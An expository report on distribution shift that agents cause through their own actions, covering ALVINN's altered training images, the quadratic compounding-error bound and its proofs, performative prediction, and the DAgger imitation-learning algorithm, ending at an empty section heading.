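# Distribution shift that agents induce through their own actions

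## How an agent's actions decide what it sees next

Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. The cause is often outside the model, such as a change of season or a company starting to use its software in a new country. An agent, meaning a system that acts over many steps, can also cause the shift itself, because each action affects its next input. If a self-driving car steers slightly too far left, its next camera image shows the road from slightly too far left. At each step, a language model that does a task by running commands reads a transcript that includes its earlier mistakes. If the training data contain nothing like the new input, the next action is also more likely to be wrong, and the input after that may be even less like the training data.

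An early and unusually clear case is ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), a small network that drove a converted Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a version that took in a 30 by 32 pixel camera image, processed it with five hidden units, and output a steering direction on a 30-unit scale from sharp left to sharp right. A person trained it by driving the van for about five minutes at about four miles per hour. For each image, the training algorithm adjusted the network's output toward the direction the person was steering at that moment.

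People drive down the middle of the road, so the recordings held no images of a van that had strayed toward the edge and no examples of how to steer it back. Pomerleau's first network, which he presented in *ALVINN* (1988), learned from 1,200 computer-drawn road scenes. He had drawn the road at many positions and angles, so the set included views from a badly placed van. In that paper, he warned that a network trained on real driving would need examples of returning to the road center after a mistake, as well as examples of accurate driving.

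Pomerleau used software to create the missing images. It made 14 extra copies of each camera frame, randomly shifted by up to 1.25 meters to either side and rotated by up to 6 degrees. He knew the camera's position and angle relative to the ground, so he could use perspective geometry to approximate the view from a displaced van. To label each copy, he assumed that the correct steering direction was the one that would bring the displaced van back to the point, a fixed distance ahead, toward which the person had been steering. In a simpler variant, described in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, he left out the rotation and shifted each frame seven times to each side in steps of 0.25 meters.

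Networks trained this way drove at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, for up to half a mile at a stretch. How much the altered images contributed is harder to say, because neither of the two papers in which Pomerleau set out the remedy reports a drive by a network trained only on a person's driving. The only drives they report without altered images are those of the earlier network, which learned from computer-drawn scenes. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) recounts that Pomerleau's car steered toward the edge of the road and could not recover, but his two papers treat that drift as a possible danger to prepare for.

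### States, policies and rollouts

The terms used in later work also describe the van. A *state* is everything the agent's next decision depends on. For ALVINN it was the current camera image, and for a language-model agent it is the whole transcript so far. ALVINN's *actions* were steering directions. A *policy* is the rule that maps a state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The network and the person at the wheel were both policies. The person was the *expert*, the policy that supplies the correct actions, and the network was the *learner*, the policy trained to copy them. *Behavior cloning* is training the learner by ordinary supervised methods on states recorded while the expert acted. ALVINN's training was behavior cloning with altered images added.

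A *rollout* is one run of a policy in its environment, and the *horizon*, written $T$, is the number of steps in that run. ALVINN could process 25 images per second, so a two-minute drive at that rate had a horizon of 3,000 steps.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write $d^t_\pi$ for the distribution of states at step $t$ when the policy $\pi$ has chosen the actions at steps 1 to $t-1$. Averaging over the run gives the policy-induced state distribution:

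$$d_\pi = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} d^t_\pi$$

A state's probability under $d_\pi$ is its share of the states pooled from every step of many runs of the policy. This distribution discards the order of the states, but it is enough to compute the policy's expected total cost, which equals $T$ times the expected cost of the policy's action in a state drawn from $d_\pi$.

Ordinary supervised learning assumes that examples are *independent and identically distributed* (i.i.d.), meaning that all training and test examples come from one fixed distribution and no draw affects another. Reading handwritten digits on envelopes fits this assumption reasonably well, because a network that mistakes a 7 for a 1 does not change which envelope comes next. When the assumption holds, the error rate on held-out examples is a fair estimate of the error rate in use.

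An acting agent breaks the assumption at a place one can point to. Laskey and colleagues write the probability of a whole rollout $\xi$, with states $x$ and actions $u$, as a product:

$$p(\xi \mid \pi) = p(x_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi(u_t \mid x_t)\; p(x_{t+1}\mid x_t, u_t)$$

The environment determines the starting state $x_0$ and the last factor, which gives the probability of each next state after a given state and action. Only the factor $\pi(u_t \mid x_t)$ belongs to the policy. If the expert and the learner drive the same van on the same road, their formulas differ only in that factor. But the action $u_t$ also appears in the last factor, where it helps determine $x_{t+1}$, so the policy influences every state except the first. A digit reader also has a policy factor, in a sense, but its output doesn't affect its next input.

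So behavior cloning minimizes the learner's error under $d_{\pi^*}$, where $\pi^*$ is the expert, while the error that matters is under $d_\pi$. This violates the assumption that the data are identically distributed. The data aren't independent either, even within the expert's own recordings. A long straight stretch of road yields many nearly identical images, and Pomerleau explained that a network trained on them would forget what it had learned about curves and always steer straight ahead. He kept a buffer of 200 images and replaced 15 at a time so that the mixture stayed varied. A buffer can reduce the dependence between neighboring frames, but it can't supply the missing states, because reshuffling pictures from the middle of the road doesn't produce any from the edge.

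Ross and colleagues explain that optimizing for $d_\pi$ directly is difficult. The designer usually doesn't know the environment's dynamics, so they can learn about $d_\pi$ only by running the policy and recording what happens. The distribution also changes with the policy, which makes the optimization problem non-convex (it can have local minima that are not the global minimum) even when the error in every state is a convex function of the policy.

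Statisticians call this type of shift *covariate shift*, meaning that the inputs at use differ from the inputs in training, while the correct answer for each input stays the same. A van at the road's edge should steer back toward the middle whoever drove it there, but the expert and the learner differ in how often they reach the edge. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) objected to the common practice of treating imitation as an i.i.d. problem because the learned policy influences its own future inputs. In the worst case, the number of mistakes then grows with the square of the horizon.

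### Shifts with other causes

Two neighboring phenomena also go under the name of distribution shift, and it is easy to run them together with the van's drift.

Sometimes the world changes by itself. Suppose a driving network trains only on dry asphalt and then meets a snowfall. Its inputs have changed, but the snow would have fallen whoever was driving. Pomerleau reports a real case with an outside cause. He trained ALVINN on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch along the right side. The network drove well in that direction. Driven the other way, the van swerved from one side of the road to the other, because the network had come to rely on the position of the ditch, and the ditch was now on the left. The network's steering had not moved the ditch. (Once the swerving began, of course, each swerve did change the next image, so an outside shift can set off the self-made one.)

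In other cases, deploying a model changes the population whose behavior it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that estimates a high risk of default for a loan applicant and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They describe such effects with a *distribution map* $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, which gives the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters $\theta$. A model is *performatively stable* if, on the data that results from its own deployment, no other model would do better. Retraining a stable model on that data would return the same model.

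*Performative Prediction* illustrates this with a biased coin whose chance of heads depends on the model's forecast. A feature takes the value +1 or −1, and the model forecasts heads with probability $0.5 + \theta$ for +1 and $0.5 - \theta$ for −1. Suppose that, at +1, the true chance of heads is $0.7 + 0.2\,\theta$. A model with $\theta = 0.2$ then forecasts 70%, but the coin lands heads 74% of the time. Retraining on those outcomes moves $\theta$ to 0.24, then to 0.248, and eventually to the stable point of 0.25, where forecast and outcome are both 75%. A model with $\theta$ at one third has a slightly lower average squared error, even though it forecasts 83% and the outcome is only 77%, because its more extreme forecast moves the coin further from even odds and makes it easier to predict.

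Repeated retraining does not always converge. If outcomes are 0 whenever the forecast is at least one half and 1 whenever it is below, each retraining flips the forecast to the other extreme indefinitely. Perdomo and colleagues prove convergence when the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) loosens the second condition, presenting algorithms that do not require the data distribution to change continuously with the model. These algorithms also need exponentially fewer deployments.

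Performative prediction resembles the van's case, since $d_\pi$ is also a distribution that depends on the model in use. Perdomo and colleagues note that any performative prediction problem can be recast as reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from the rewards of their actions. One difference is that the bank's model can change the correct answer as well as the inputs, because a person who would have repaid at 5% interest may not repay at 15%. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) accordingly lets deployment alter both the features and the outcomes given those features. In the van's case, the right steering direction for each image stays the same.

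The other difference is that the basic distribution map is stateless, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) put it in *Performative Prediction*, meaning that the same model meets the same distribution whenever it is deployed. The bank can also collect data and retrain between deployments. Inside a rollout, the state at step 50 depends on what happened at steps 1 to 49, and the van is not retrained between frames.

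This report is about the shift an agent causes in its own inputs within one run.

### A road with two positions

A toy example shows how much the two error rates can differ. Suppose the road has only two states, *middle* and *edge*. The correct action is to go straight in the middle and to steer back at the edge. A correct action always puts the van in the middle at the next step, and a wrong one always puts it at the edge. Every rollout starts in the middle and lasts 100 steps.

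The expert never errs, so all of its recorded states are *middle*. The learner has copied it well there and acts wrongly only 1% of the time. At the edge it has had no training data at all, and it goes straight on 98% of the time. Held-out recordings of the expert give it an error rate of 1%. Its own rollouts go like this:

| Step | Chance that the van is at the edge | Chance of a wrong action |
|---|---|---|
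| 1 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 8.0% | 8.8% |
| 50 | 25.8% | 26.1% |
| 100 | 31.7% | 31.7% |
| Average over 100 steps | 22.8% | 23.1% |

The middle column gives the edge's share of $d^t_\pi$ from step 1 to step 100, and its last entry gives the edge's share of $d_\pi$. At every step, the learner is wrong 1% of the time in the middle and 98% of the time at the edge. Only the weights on these two error rates change. The expert's distribution puts all its weight on the 1% rate, while the learner's puts 22.8% on the 98% rate.

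Laskey and colleagues split a learner's total expected error into the loss, which is the error it would make on the expert's states, and the shift, which is the extra error from visiting its own states instead. Over these 100 steps, the loss is 1 mistake and the shift is about 22.

If training on edge images like those Pomerleau created lets the learner steer back correctly 90% of the time, and nothing else changes, its average error over a rollout falls from 23.1% to 1.1%. Its error on the expert's recordings is still 1%.

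## The quadratic bound on compounding errors

Ross and Bagnell proved a limit, which holds in any environment, on how much the shift from the expert's states to the learner's own can worsen the learner's performance.

Suppose that every action in every state has an immediate cost between 0 and 1, and let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of running the policy $\pi$ for $T$ steps. The expert is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state. A *mistake* is any action other than the one the expert would have taken there. The learner's error rate $\epsilon$ is its chance of a mistake in a state drawn from the expert's distribution:

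$$\epsilon = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi^*}}\big[\mathbf{1}(\pi(s) \neq \pi^*(s))\big]$$

Held-out recordings of the expert estimate exactly this number. The theorem is

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

In an ordinary supervised problem, $T$ predictions with error rate $\epsilon$ produce $T\epsilon$ errors on average. In *An Invitation to Imitation*, Bagnell (2015) writes that one would hope for the same in imitation, but one early error can lead to a long sequence of mistakes. In a driving game he describes, a learner trained on a person's recordings quickly left the road. The usual explanations for a bad predictor didn't apply, since a linear predictor was adequate for the task, errors on held-out recordings were close to the training errors, and the learner failed even with a very large training set.

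### The proof

Suppose the expert drives the van while the learner sits in the passenger seat. At every step the learner names the action it would take, and the expert ignores it. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the chance that the learner names a wrong action at step $t$, and let $\epsilon$ be the average of $\epsilon_t$ over the $T$ steps. The sum of the $\epsilon_t$ is then $T\epsilon$.

If the learner takes the wheel and the same random events occur in the environment, the drive is identical to the expert's until the learner's first mistake, because until then the learner takes the same actions as the expert. So the chance that the learner at the wheel has made a mistake by step $t$ equals the chance that the learner in the passenger seat has named at least one wrong action by step $t$. That chance is at most $\epsilon_1 + \dots + \epsilon_t$, since the probability that at least one of several events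 happens never exceeds the sum of their probabilities (the *union bound*).

The learner's first mistake may take the van into states that the expert never visits. Since $\epsilon$ does not measure the learner's actions in such states, the bound has to assume that every one of them is as bad as possible. From the first mistake onward, each step costs the learner at most 1 and the expert at least 0, so the learner's extra cost is at most 1 per step. Before the first mistake, the extra cost is zero. The learner's expected extra cost at step $t$ is therefore at most the probability that it has made a mistake by step $t$.

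All that remains is to add up the steps:

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\epsilon_i \;=\; \sum_{i=1}^{T}(T-i+1)\,\epsilon_i \;\le\; T\sum_{i=1}^{T}\epsilon_i \;=\; T^2\epsilon$$

In the middle expression, the chance of a mistake at step $i$ counts once for that step and once for every step after it. Over 100 steps, a mistake at the first step has a weight of 100 and a mistake at the last has a weight of 1. The last inequality replaces every weight with the largest one. If the learner is equally likely to err at every step, this roughly doubles the result, because the weighted sum is $\epsilon\,T(T+1)/2$. The sum comes close to $T^2\epsilon$ only if the learner makes its mistakes at the beginning.

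Attia and Dayan (2018), in *Global overview of Imitation Learning*, reproduce the proof by tracking the probability that the policy has made no mistake so far, and arrive at the same double sum. Syed and Schapire, in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, found a similar bound at about the same time as Ross and Bagnell. They divided runs into good ones, in which the two policies agree at every step, and bad ones. Bad runs make up at most a fraction $T\epsilon$ of the expert's runs, and each can lose at most the full reward of $T$ steps.

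Janson's Harvard lecture *Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning* (2024) gives a shorter proof that makes it easier to see where the two factors of $T$ come from. It uses a standard identity to write the gap between two policies as a sum over the steps of the expert's run. Each step's term is the loss from taking the learner's action instead of the expert's, with the learner acting from then on. The term is zero wherever the two agree. They disagree at $T\epsilon$ steps on average, and each disagreement can add at most $T$, the length of the run, so the gap is at most $T \times T\epsilon$.

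### An example that reaches the bound

Ross and Bagnell also constructed a problem in which the learner's total cost is

$$J(\pi) = (1 - \epsilon T)\,J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

The formula can be read as an average over two outcomes of the first step. With probability $1 - \epsilon T$, the learner starts correctly, and the rest of its run costs the same as the expert's. With probability $\epsilon T$, it makes a mistake and never recovers, so each of the $T$ steps costs 1. The second outcome contributes $\epsilon T \times T$, which is the $T^2\epsilon$ in the formula. When the expert's cost is zero, the learner's extra cost equals the bound exactly.

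Janson works through a problem of this type with three states. From the starting state, one action leads to a good state, which gives a reward of 1 per step, and the other leads to a bad state, which gives no reward. The expert always chooses the good state and stays there. The learner chooses the bad state with probability $T\epsilon$ and then never leaves it. The learner's action in the bad state is also wrong, but it doesn't count toward the error rate because the expert never visits that state. On the expert's path, the learner can go wrong only at the first of $T$ steps, so its average error rate is $T\epsilon/T = \epsilon$.

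With a horizon of 100 and an error rate of 1 in 10,000, this learner takes the wrong turn in 1% of its runs. In those runs it loses the reward of the remaining 99 steps, so its expected loss is 0.99. If it lost the reward of only one step per mistake, its expected loss would be 0.01.

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, point out a limitation of Ross and Bagnell's example: after a single recorded run of the expert, behavior cloning loses nothing on it. So the example proves that a policy with error rate $\epsilon$ *can* cost $T^2\epsilon$ more than the expert, but it doesn't prove that training on the expert's recordings has to produce such a policy. (Rajaraman and colleagues then constructed harder problems, on which no learner avoids quadratic growth.)

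### A sequence that copies its own errors

Matti Kääriäinen had already demonstrated quadratic growth in 2006 in a setting without dynamics, where a program predicts a sequence of outputs, each computed from the one before. Ross and colleagues quote his formula for the expected number of mistakes, which can be derived using a very simple sequence.

Suppose each output is 0 or 1 and the correct output is always 0. The learner produces each output by copying the previous one, starting from a correct 0. Each copy fails independently with probability $\epsilon$, and a failure turns a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. If the learner is given the correct previous value at every step, it makes $T\epsilon$ mistakes on average over $T$ steps. If it has to copy its own previous output, one failure makes that output and all later ones wrong until a second failure flips the value back to 0.

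Let $w_t$ be the chance that output $t$ is wrong. There are two ways for this to happen. Either the previous output was wrong and the learner copied it faithfully, or the previous output was right and the copy failed:

$$w_t = (1-\epsilon)\,w_{t-1} + \epsilon\,(1 - w_{t-1}) = \epsilon + (1-2\epsilon)\,w_{t-1}, \qquad w_0 = 0$$

The solution is

$$w_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - (1-2\epsilon)^t\big)$$

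and one can check it by substitution. It starts near $\epsilon$ and rises toward one half, since after many flips the output is as likely to be wrong as right. The expected number of mistakes is the sum of $w_t$ over the sequence. Summing the geometric series gives Kääriäinen's formula:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t = \frac{T}{2} - \frac{1 - (1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

For $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, the power $0.98^{101}$ is about 0.130, so the middle term is about 21.75 and the total is $50 - 21.75 + 0.5$, or about 29 mistakes. The same learner makes one mistake on average if it is given the correct previous value at each step. Without that correction, its output is wrong 32% of the time by step 50 and 43% of the time by step 100, although the chance of a failed copy is still 1% at each step.

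The blog post *What is the right form of modularity in structured prediction?* treats the same effect as a design problem. One reply, apparently by Kääriäinen, gives an equivalent form of the formula. The total error is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon T^2$ for short sequences and about $T/2$ for long ones, because errors begin to cancel each other in long sequences. According to the reply, the result applies only when the program predicts each output from just the current input and its prediction for the previous output.

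The post's alternative is to train a separate predictor for each position, which uses all the inputs but none of the earlier outputs. If these predictors have an average error rate of $\epsilon$, the expected total error is $T\epsilon$. But each predictor has a harder task. Another reply describes sequences in which a single input, at any position, determines how to label all the others. A program that reads its previous output can pass this information along, whereas each separate predictor must learn to find that input.

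### Adding up and compounding

If every step has an error rate of $\epsilon$ whatever happened before, errors *accumulate* without causing one another, and the expected total over $T$ steps is $T\epsilon$. Reading 1,000 envelopes therefore produces, on average, ten times as many errors as reading 100.

When the steps are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in $T$ steps is $1 - (1-\epsilon)^T$. This probability matters for a task that a single error ruins, and it rises quickly with $T$. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 20 independent steps without a mistake only 36% of the time. The agent's error rate at step 20 is still 5%, so its errors are not compounding, even though the formula multiplies probabilities.

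Errors *compound*, in the strict sense, when earlier mistakes raise the chance of later ones. To distinguish compounding from other ways errors accumulate, we can imagine resetting the agent after each step to the state it would have reached without a mistake. This would not affect an envelope reader or the agent with 20 independent steps, but it would reduce the total in Kääriäinen's sequence from 29 mistakes to 1.

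The table compares these quantities for an error rate of 1%. The "No recovery" column follows an informal argument by Rajaraman and colleagues, in which the first mistake comes at step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$ and every step from then on is lost.

| Steps | Expected mistakes if they only add up | Chance of at least one mistake | Expected mistakes in Kääriäinen's sequence | Expected mistakes with no recovery | $T^2\epsilon$ |
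|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 9.6% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 63.4% | 28.7 | 37.2 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | over 99.9% | 475.5 | 901.0 | 10,000 |

Between 10 and 100 steps, the mistakes in Kääriäinen's sequence increase about 55-fold, which is much closer to the hundredfold increase of quadratic growth than to the tenfold increase of linear growth. Between 100 and 1,000 steps, they increase less than 17-fold. Growth must slow because a run can't contain more mistakes than steps. It is quadratic only while $T\epsilon$ is small, before most runs have gone wrong.

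### What the bound leaves open

A learner's extra cost can be far below the theorem's upper bound. The road learner has an error rate of 1% and a horizon of 100, so if each mistake has a cost of 1, the bound on its extra cost is 100, but it makes about 23 mistakes.

A bound of 100 is also uninformative, because 100 steps can't cost more than 100. In general, $T^2\epsilon$ reaches $T$ when $T\epsilon$ reaches 1, and from that point on the bound is uninformative. For ALVINN's two-minute drive of 3,000 steps, the bound is informative only if the error rate is below 1 in 3,000. To guarantee that the extra cost stays under a tenth of the maximum, the error rate would have to be 1 in 30,000 or less. Confirming a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 90,000 independent held-out images without a single mistake. An hour of driving at ALVINN's frame rate would produce that many images,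 but they would not be independent.

Human experts pose a further difficulty because they don't always do the same thing in the same situation. Syed and Schapire dropped the assumption of a deterministic expert, and their bound became $2\sqrt{\epsilon}\,T^2$ for rewards between 0 and 1. At an error rate of 1 in 10,000, this is 200 times as large as $T^2\epsilon$. Part of the difficulty is that disagreeing with such an expert may do no harm. In their example, an optimal expert picks at random between two equally good actions, and a learner that always picks the same one disagrees half the time but loses nothing. They also proved that when the expert is close to optimal, the loss is again proportional to $\epsilon$ rather than $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, though with a factor of $T^3$.

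Counting mistakes works even less well when actions are continuous. Two steering angles almost never match exactly, so nearly every action would count as a mistake and $\epsilon$ would be close to 1. Errors can also grow faster than quadratically in this setting. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) gives an example in which they compound exponentially in the horizon.

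Finally, the proof assumes that every step after the first mistake costs the maximum, even if the van would have drifted back to the middle of the road by itself. Bagnell therefore suggests reading $T$ as an effective horizon, meaning how long any one mistake can propagate, which may be much shorter than the run. Ross and colleagues proved a bound that accounts for recovery directly. If a single wrong action adds at most $u$ to the total cost when the expert takes over immediately afterward, the learner's extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$, which is linear in the horizon as long as $u$ doesn't grow with it. But in that bound $\epsilon$ is the learner's error rate on the states it reaches itself, which can't be measured from recordings of the expert.

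## DAgger and the expert who labels the learner's own states

The direct way to correct errors on the learner's own states is to let the learner act, record every state it reaches, and ask the expert what it would have done in each. The learner then trains on these states with the expert's actions as labels. Pomerleau's altered camera images were a substitute for such data.

The trouble with this remedy is that training changes the policy, and the new policy reaches different states, which the expert has not yet labeled. The methods below differ mainly in how they deal with this.

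### Forward training and SMILe

Ross and Bagnell proposed two such methods in the 2010 paper that contains the quadratic bound. *Forward training* uses a separate policy for each time step. The state at step 1 doesn't depend on any action, so the first policy can learn to copy the expert there. That policy then acts for one step in many runs, the expert labels the resulting states, and the second policy trains on them. Policies 1 to $t-1$ are fixed by the time policy $t$ trains, so policy $t$ trains on the same distribution of states that it will meet in a rollout. Its training error is therefore a fair estimate of its rollout error.

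This method requires training a separate policy for each of the $T$ steps, one after another. ALVINN's two-minute drive would take 3,000 networks, each trained on new drives by all the networks before it. Training can't stop early, because the remaining steps would have no policy. If a van drives until it reaches its destination, $T$ isn't fixed in advance.

*SMILe* (Stochastic Mixing Iterative Learning) uses the same rule at every step, but the rule is a random mixture of policies. At first the mixture consists only of the expert, $\pi_0$. In iteration $n$, the current mixture drives, a new policy $\hat\pi_n$ learns to copy the expert on the states of those drives, and a little probability passes from the expert to the new policy:

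$$\pi_n = \pi_{n-1} + \alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}(\hat\pi_n - \pi_0)$$

At each step, the mixture picks one of its members at random and takes that member's action. The expert's share after $n$ iterations is $(1-\alpha)^n$. With a small $\alpha$, the mixture and the states it reaches change only slightly between iterations. After the last iteration, the designer removes the expert and scales up the other shares to sum to one.

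Ross and colleagues objected that some policies in the mixture are worse than others, which can make the controller unstable. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the value they used in their experiments, the policy with the largest share is the first one, a plain behavior-cloning policy trained only on the expert's own states. After 20 iterations and the removal of the expert, it chooses 11.4% of the actions, or about one every two seconds at five decisions per second, while the twentieth policy chooses 1.5%. The theoretical guarantee also requires $\alpha$ of order $1/T^2$ and a number of iterations of order $T^2 \log T$, which is about 46,000 for a horizon of 100, ignoring constants.

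### The DAgger algorithm

Ross and colleagues wanted one deterministic policy for all time steps. Their algorithm, *DAgger* (short for Dataset Aggregation), goes as follows:

1. Start with an empty dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and any policy $\hat\pi_1$.
2. In iteration $i$, form the mixture $\pi_i = \beta_i\pi^* + (1-\beta_i)\hat\pi_i$. At each step the expert acts with probability $\beta_i$, and otherwise the learner acts.
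3. Run this mixture for $T$ steps, once or several times.
4. Ask the expert for its action $\pi^*(s)$ in every state $s$ that the runs visited, and store the pairs $(s, \pi^*(s))$ as $\mathcal{D}_i$.
5. Add $\mathcal{D}_i$ to $\mathcal{D}$.
6. Train the next policy, $\hat\pi_{i+1}$, on all of $\mathcal{D}$ by ordinary supervised learning.
7. After $N$ iterations, return the policy that performs best in validation.

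In line 4, the label is the expert's action even when the van carried out the learner's action. The learner's action affects only where the run goes next. The validation in line 7 must compare the policies on the states that each one reaches by itself, because comparing them on recordings of the expert would bring back the distribution shift.

Usually $\beta_1 = 1$, so the expert drives throughout the first iteration and the designer doesn't need a starting policy. After that, $\beta_i$ can shrink by a constant factor each iteration, as in $\beta_i = p^{\,i-1}$. The theory requires only that the average of the $\beta_i$ goes to zero as the number of iterations grows. In the simplest version, the expert drives only in the first iteration.

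Suppose we apply DAgger to the road with two positions, *middle* and *edge*, and each iteration consists of 10 runs of 100 steps. In iteration 1 the expert drives, so the dataset receives 1,000 images of the middle of the road, all labeled "straight". The learner trained on them is the one from the earlier example, which nearly always goes wrong at the edge.

In iteration 2 this learner drives, and the expert labels each image with the correct action without touching the wheel. The van spends 22.8% of its steps at the edge, so the expert labels about 228 edge images with "steer back". The dataset now holds 2,000 images. Suppose training on them produces the improved learner from the earlier example, which steers back correctly 90% of the time.

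The next iteration would add only about 11 edge images, because the improved learner rarely reaches the edge. A policy trained only on the newest data would have almost no examples of steering back and might drift off the road again. DAgger keeps the 228 earlier examples in its growing dataset.

Letting the expert share control also has a drawback in the road example. With $\beta_2 = 0.5$, the expert would correct the van so quickly that iteration 2 would yield about 10 edge images instead of 228. Ross and colleagues still consider the mixture useful because the first few learners make many mistakes and may visit states that no later policy will reach.

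### Recoverability and the bound $uT\epsilon$

The value of good behavior on the learner's own states depends on how much damage a single mistake does. Let $Q^*_t(s,a)$ be the expected total cost from step $t$ to the end of the run if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the expert acts from step $t+1$ onward. The number $u$ is the largest extra cost of one wrong action:

$$Q^*_t(s,a) - Q^*_t(s,\pi^*(s)) \le u$$

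for every step $t$, every action $a$, and every state $s$ that the learner can reach at that step. A small $u$ means high *recoverability*. The theorem is that a learner with error rate $\epsilon$ on its own states satisfies

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$$

The proof replaces the learner with the expert one step at a time. In a run of three steps, where L marks a step on which the learner acts and E one on which the expert acts, the learner's run is LLL and the expert's is EEE. The runs LLE and LEE lie between them, so the total gap in cost is the sum of three smaller gaps: LLL against LLE, LLE against LEE, and LEE against EEE.

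Each pair differs in a single step. In LLE and LEE, the learner chooses the first action and the expert the third, so only the second action can differ. Both runs reach step 2 with the same distribution of states, $d^2_\pi$, because the learner chose everything up to that point. If learner and expert agree in the state at step 2, the gap is zero. If they disagree, the gap is at most $u$, because the expert takes over immediately afterward. The expected gap for this pair is therefore at most $u$ times the chance that the learner errs at step 2 of its own run. The same holds at every step of a longer run, and with $\epsilon_t$ for the learner's chance of a mistake at step $t$ of its own run, the sum is

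$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^t_\pi}\big[Q^*_t(s,\pi(s)) - Q^*_t(s,\pi^*(s))\big] \le u\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t = uT\epsilon$$

Janson's proof of the quadratic bound uses states from the expert's run, not the learner's, and puts the learner in control after each disagreement.

If the cost is the number of mistakes, $u$ is at most 1, because the expert makes no further mistakes after taking over. On the two-position road, the bound for the behavior-cloning learner is then $1 \times 100 \times 23.1\%$, or about 23 mistakes, which is the number it makes. The linear bound alone therefore doesn't reduce behavior cloning's mistakes. The 23.1% error rate already includes the effect of compounding, and a learner has to lower that rate to make fewer mistakes.

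When costs depend on where the van is, $u$ stays small if the expert can return to its usual states within a few steps. If the effect of a mistake halves at every step, a mistake with an initial cost of 1 adds at most $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \dots = 2$ in total, however long the run is. If the effect fades by only 10% per step, the total can approach 10. On a road beside a cliff, a wrong action early in the run can cost about $T$, because the expert can't recover once the van goes over the edge. The bound is then $T^2\epsilon$, the same as for behavior cloning. Because the definition of $u$ covers all actions, a single disastrous one makes $u$ large even if the learner almost never chooses it.

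### Why one of the policies must do well on its own states

DAgger trains each policy on states that earlier policies reached, but the theorem requires a policy with a low error rate on the states it reaches itself. Ross and colleagues resolved this mismatch with a result from *online learning*, in which an algorithm makes a choice in each of many rounds and learns the loss from that choice only afterward.

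In round $i$ the algorithm picks a policy $\hat\pi_i$ from the class $\Pi$ of policies it can represent. It then receives a loss function $\ell_i$ and pays $\ell_i(\hat\pi_i)$. The loss functions may change from round to round, even adversarially. After $N$ rounds, let $A_N$ be the average loss that the algorithm paid per round, and let $B_N$ be the average that the best single policy, chosen with hindsight, would have paid. The algorithm's average *regret* is the difference between the two, and $\gamma_N$ is an upper limit on it:

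$$A_N - B_N \le \gamma_N$$

A *no-regret* algorithm is one for which $\gamma_N$ goes to zero as the number of rounds grows.

Now let the loss in round $i$ be a policy's error on the states that round $i$'s policy reaches, and suppose for simplicity that the expert never chooses the actions during data collection. Then $A_N$ is the average error of the $N$ policies, each measured on the states it reaches, and $B_N$ is the error of the single policy that best fits all the collected data, which Ross and colleagues call $\epsilon_N$. By the inequality, the average error is at most $\epsilon_N + \gamma_N$. At least one policy does no worse than the average, so its error on its own states is also at most $\epsilon_N + \gamma_N$.

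For example, suppose one policy could fit the data from all 20 iterations with an error of 1%, and the average regret is 2%. Then the 20 policies have an average error of at most 3%, each measured on the states it visits, so at least one of them has an error of 3% or less.

This argument doesn't require the policies to converge. The learner could keep failing only if each new round took it to states that its earlier data had not prepared it for. But those states all enter the dataset, and if one policy can handle them all, a no-regret learner can't keep making serious mistakes forever.

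DAgger qualifies as a no-regret algorithm because retraining on the whole dataset amounts to a known strategy, *Follow-the-Leader*, which always picks the policy that would have done best so far. This strategy has no regret when the loss is *strongly convex*, meaning that it curves upward by at least a fixed amount everywhere, so that one more batch of data can move its minimum only a little. The regret then shrinks roughly as $1/N$. After about $T$ iterations, up to logarithmic factors, it adds an error of order $1/T$ per step, or a constant number of mistakes per run. Together with the bound on the cost of mistakes, this gives DAgger's guarantee. After a number of iterations of order $uT$, again up to logarithmic factors, one of the policies satisfies

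$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

When the expert chooses some of the actions during data collection, the data come from states visited by the mixture of expert and learner, not by the learner alone. If the expert acts with probability $\beta_i$ at each of the $T$ steps in iteration $i$, the chance that it acts at least once in a run is at most $T\beta_i$, which limits how far the two state distributions can differ. This limit is informative only when $\beta_i$ is below $1/T$. With a horizon of 100 and a $\beta_i$ that starts at 1 and halves each iteration, the limit is vacuous for the first seven iterations.

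The guarantee also assumes unlimited runs in each iteration. With only a few runs in each, Ross and colleagues need on the order of $T^2$ iterations, though they expect that a finer analysis could reduce this to roughly $T$. Even $T$ iterations is a lot for a long task, and in their experiments they stopped after 20. The theorem explains why the procedure should eventually work, but it is a poor predictor of how many iterations that will take.

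### What DAgger needs from the expert and the learner

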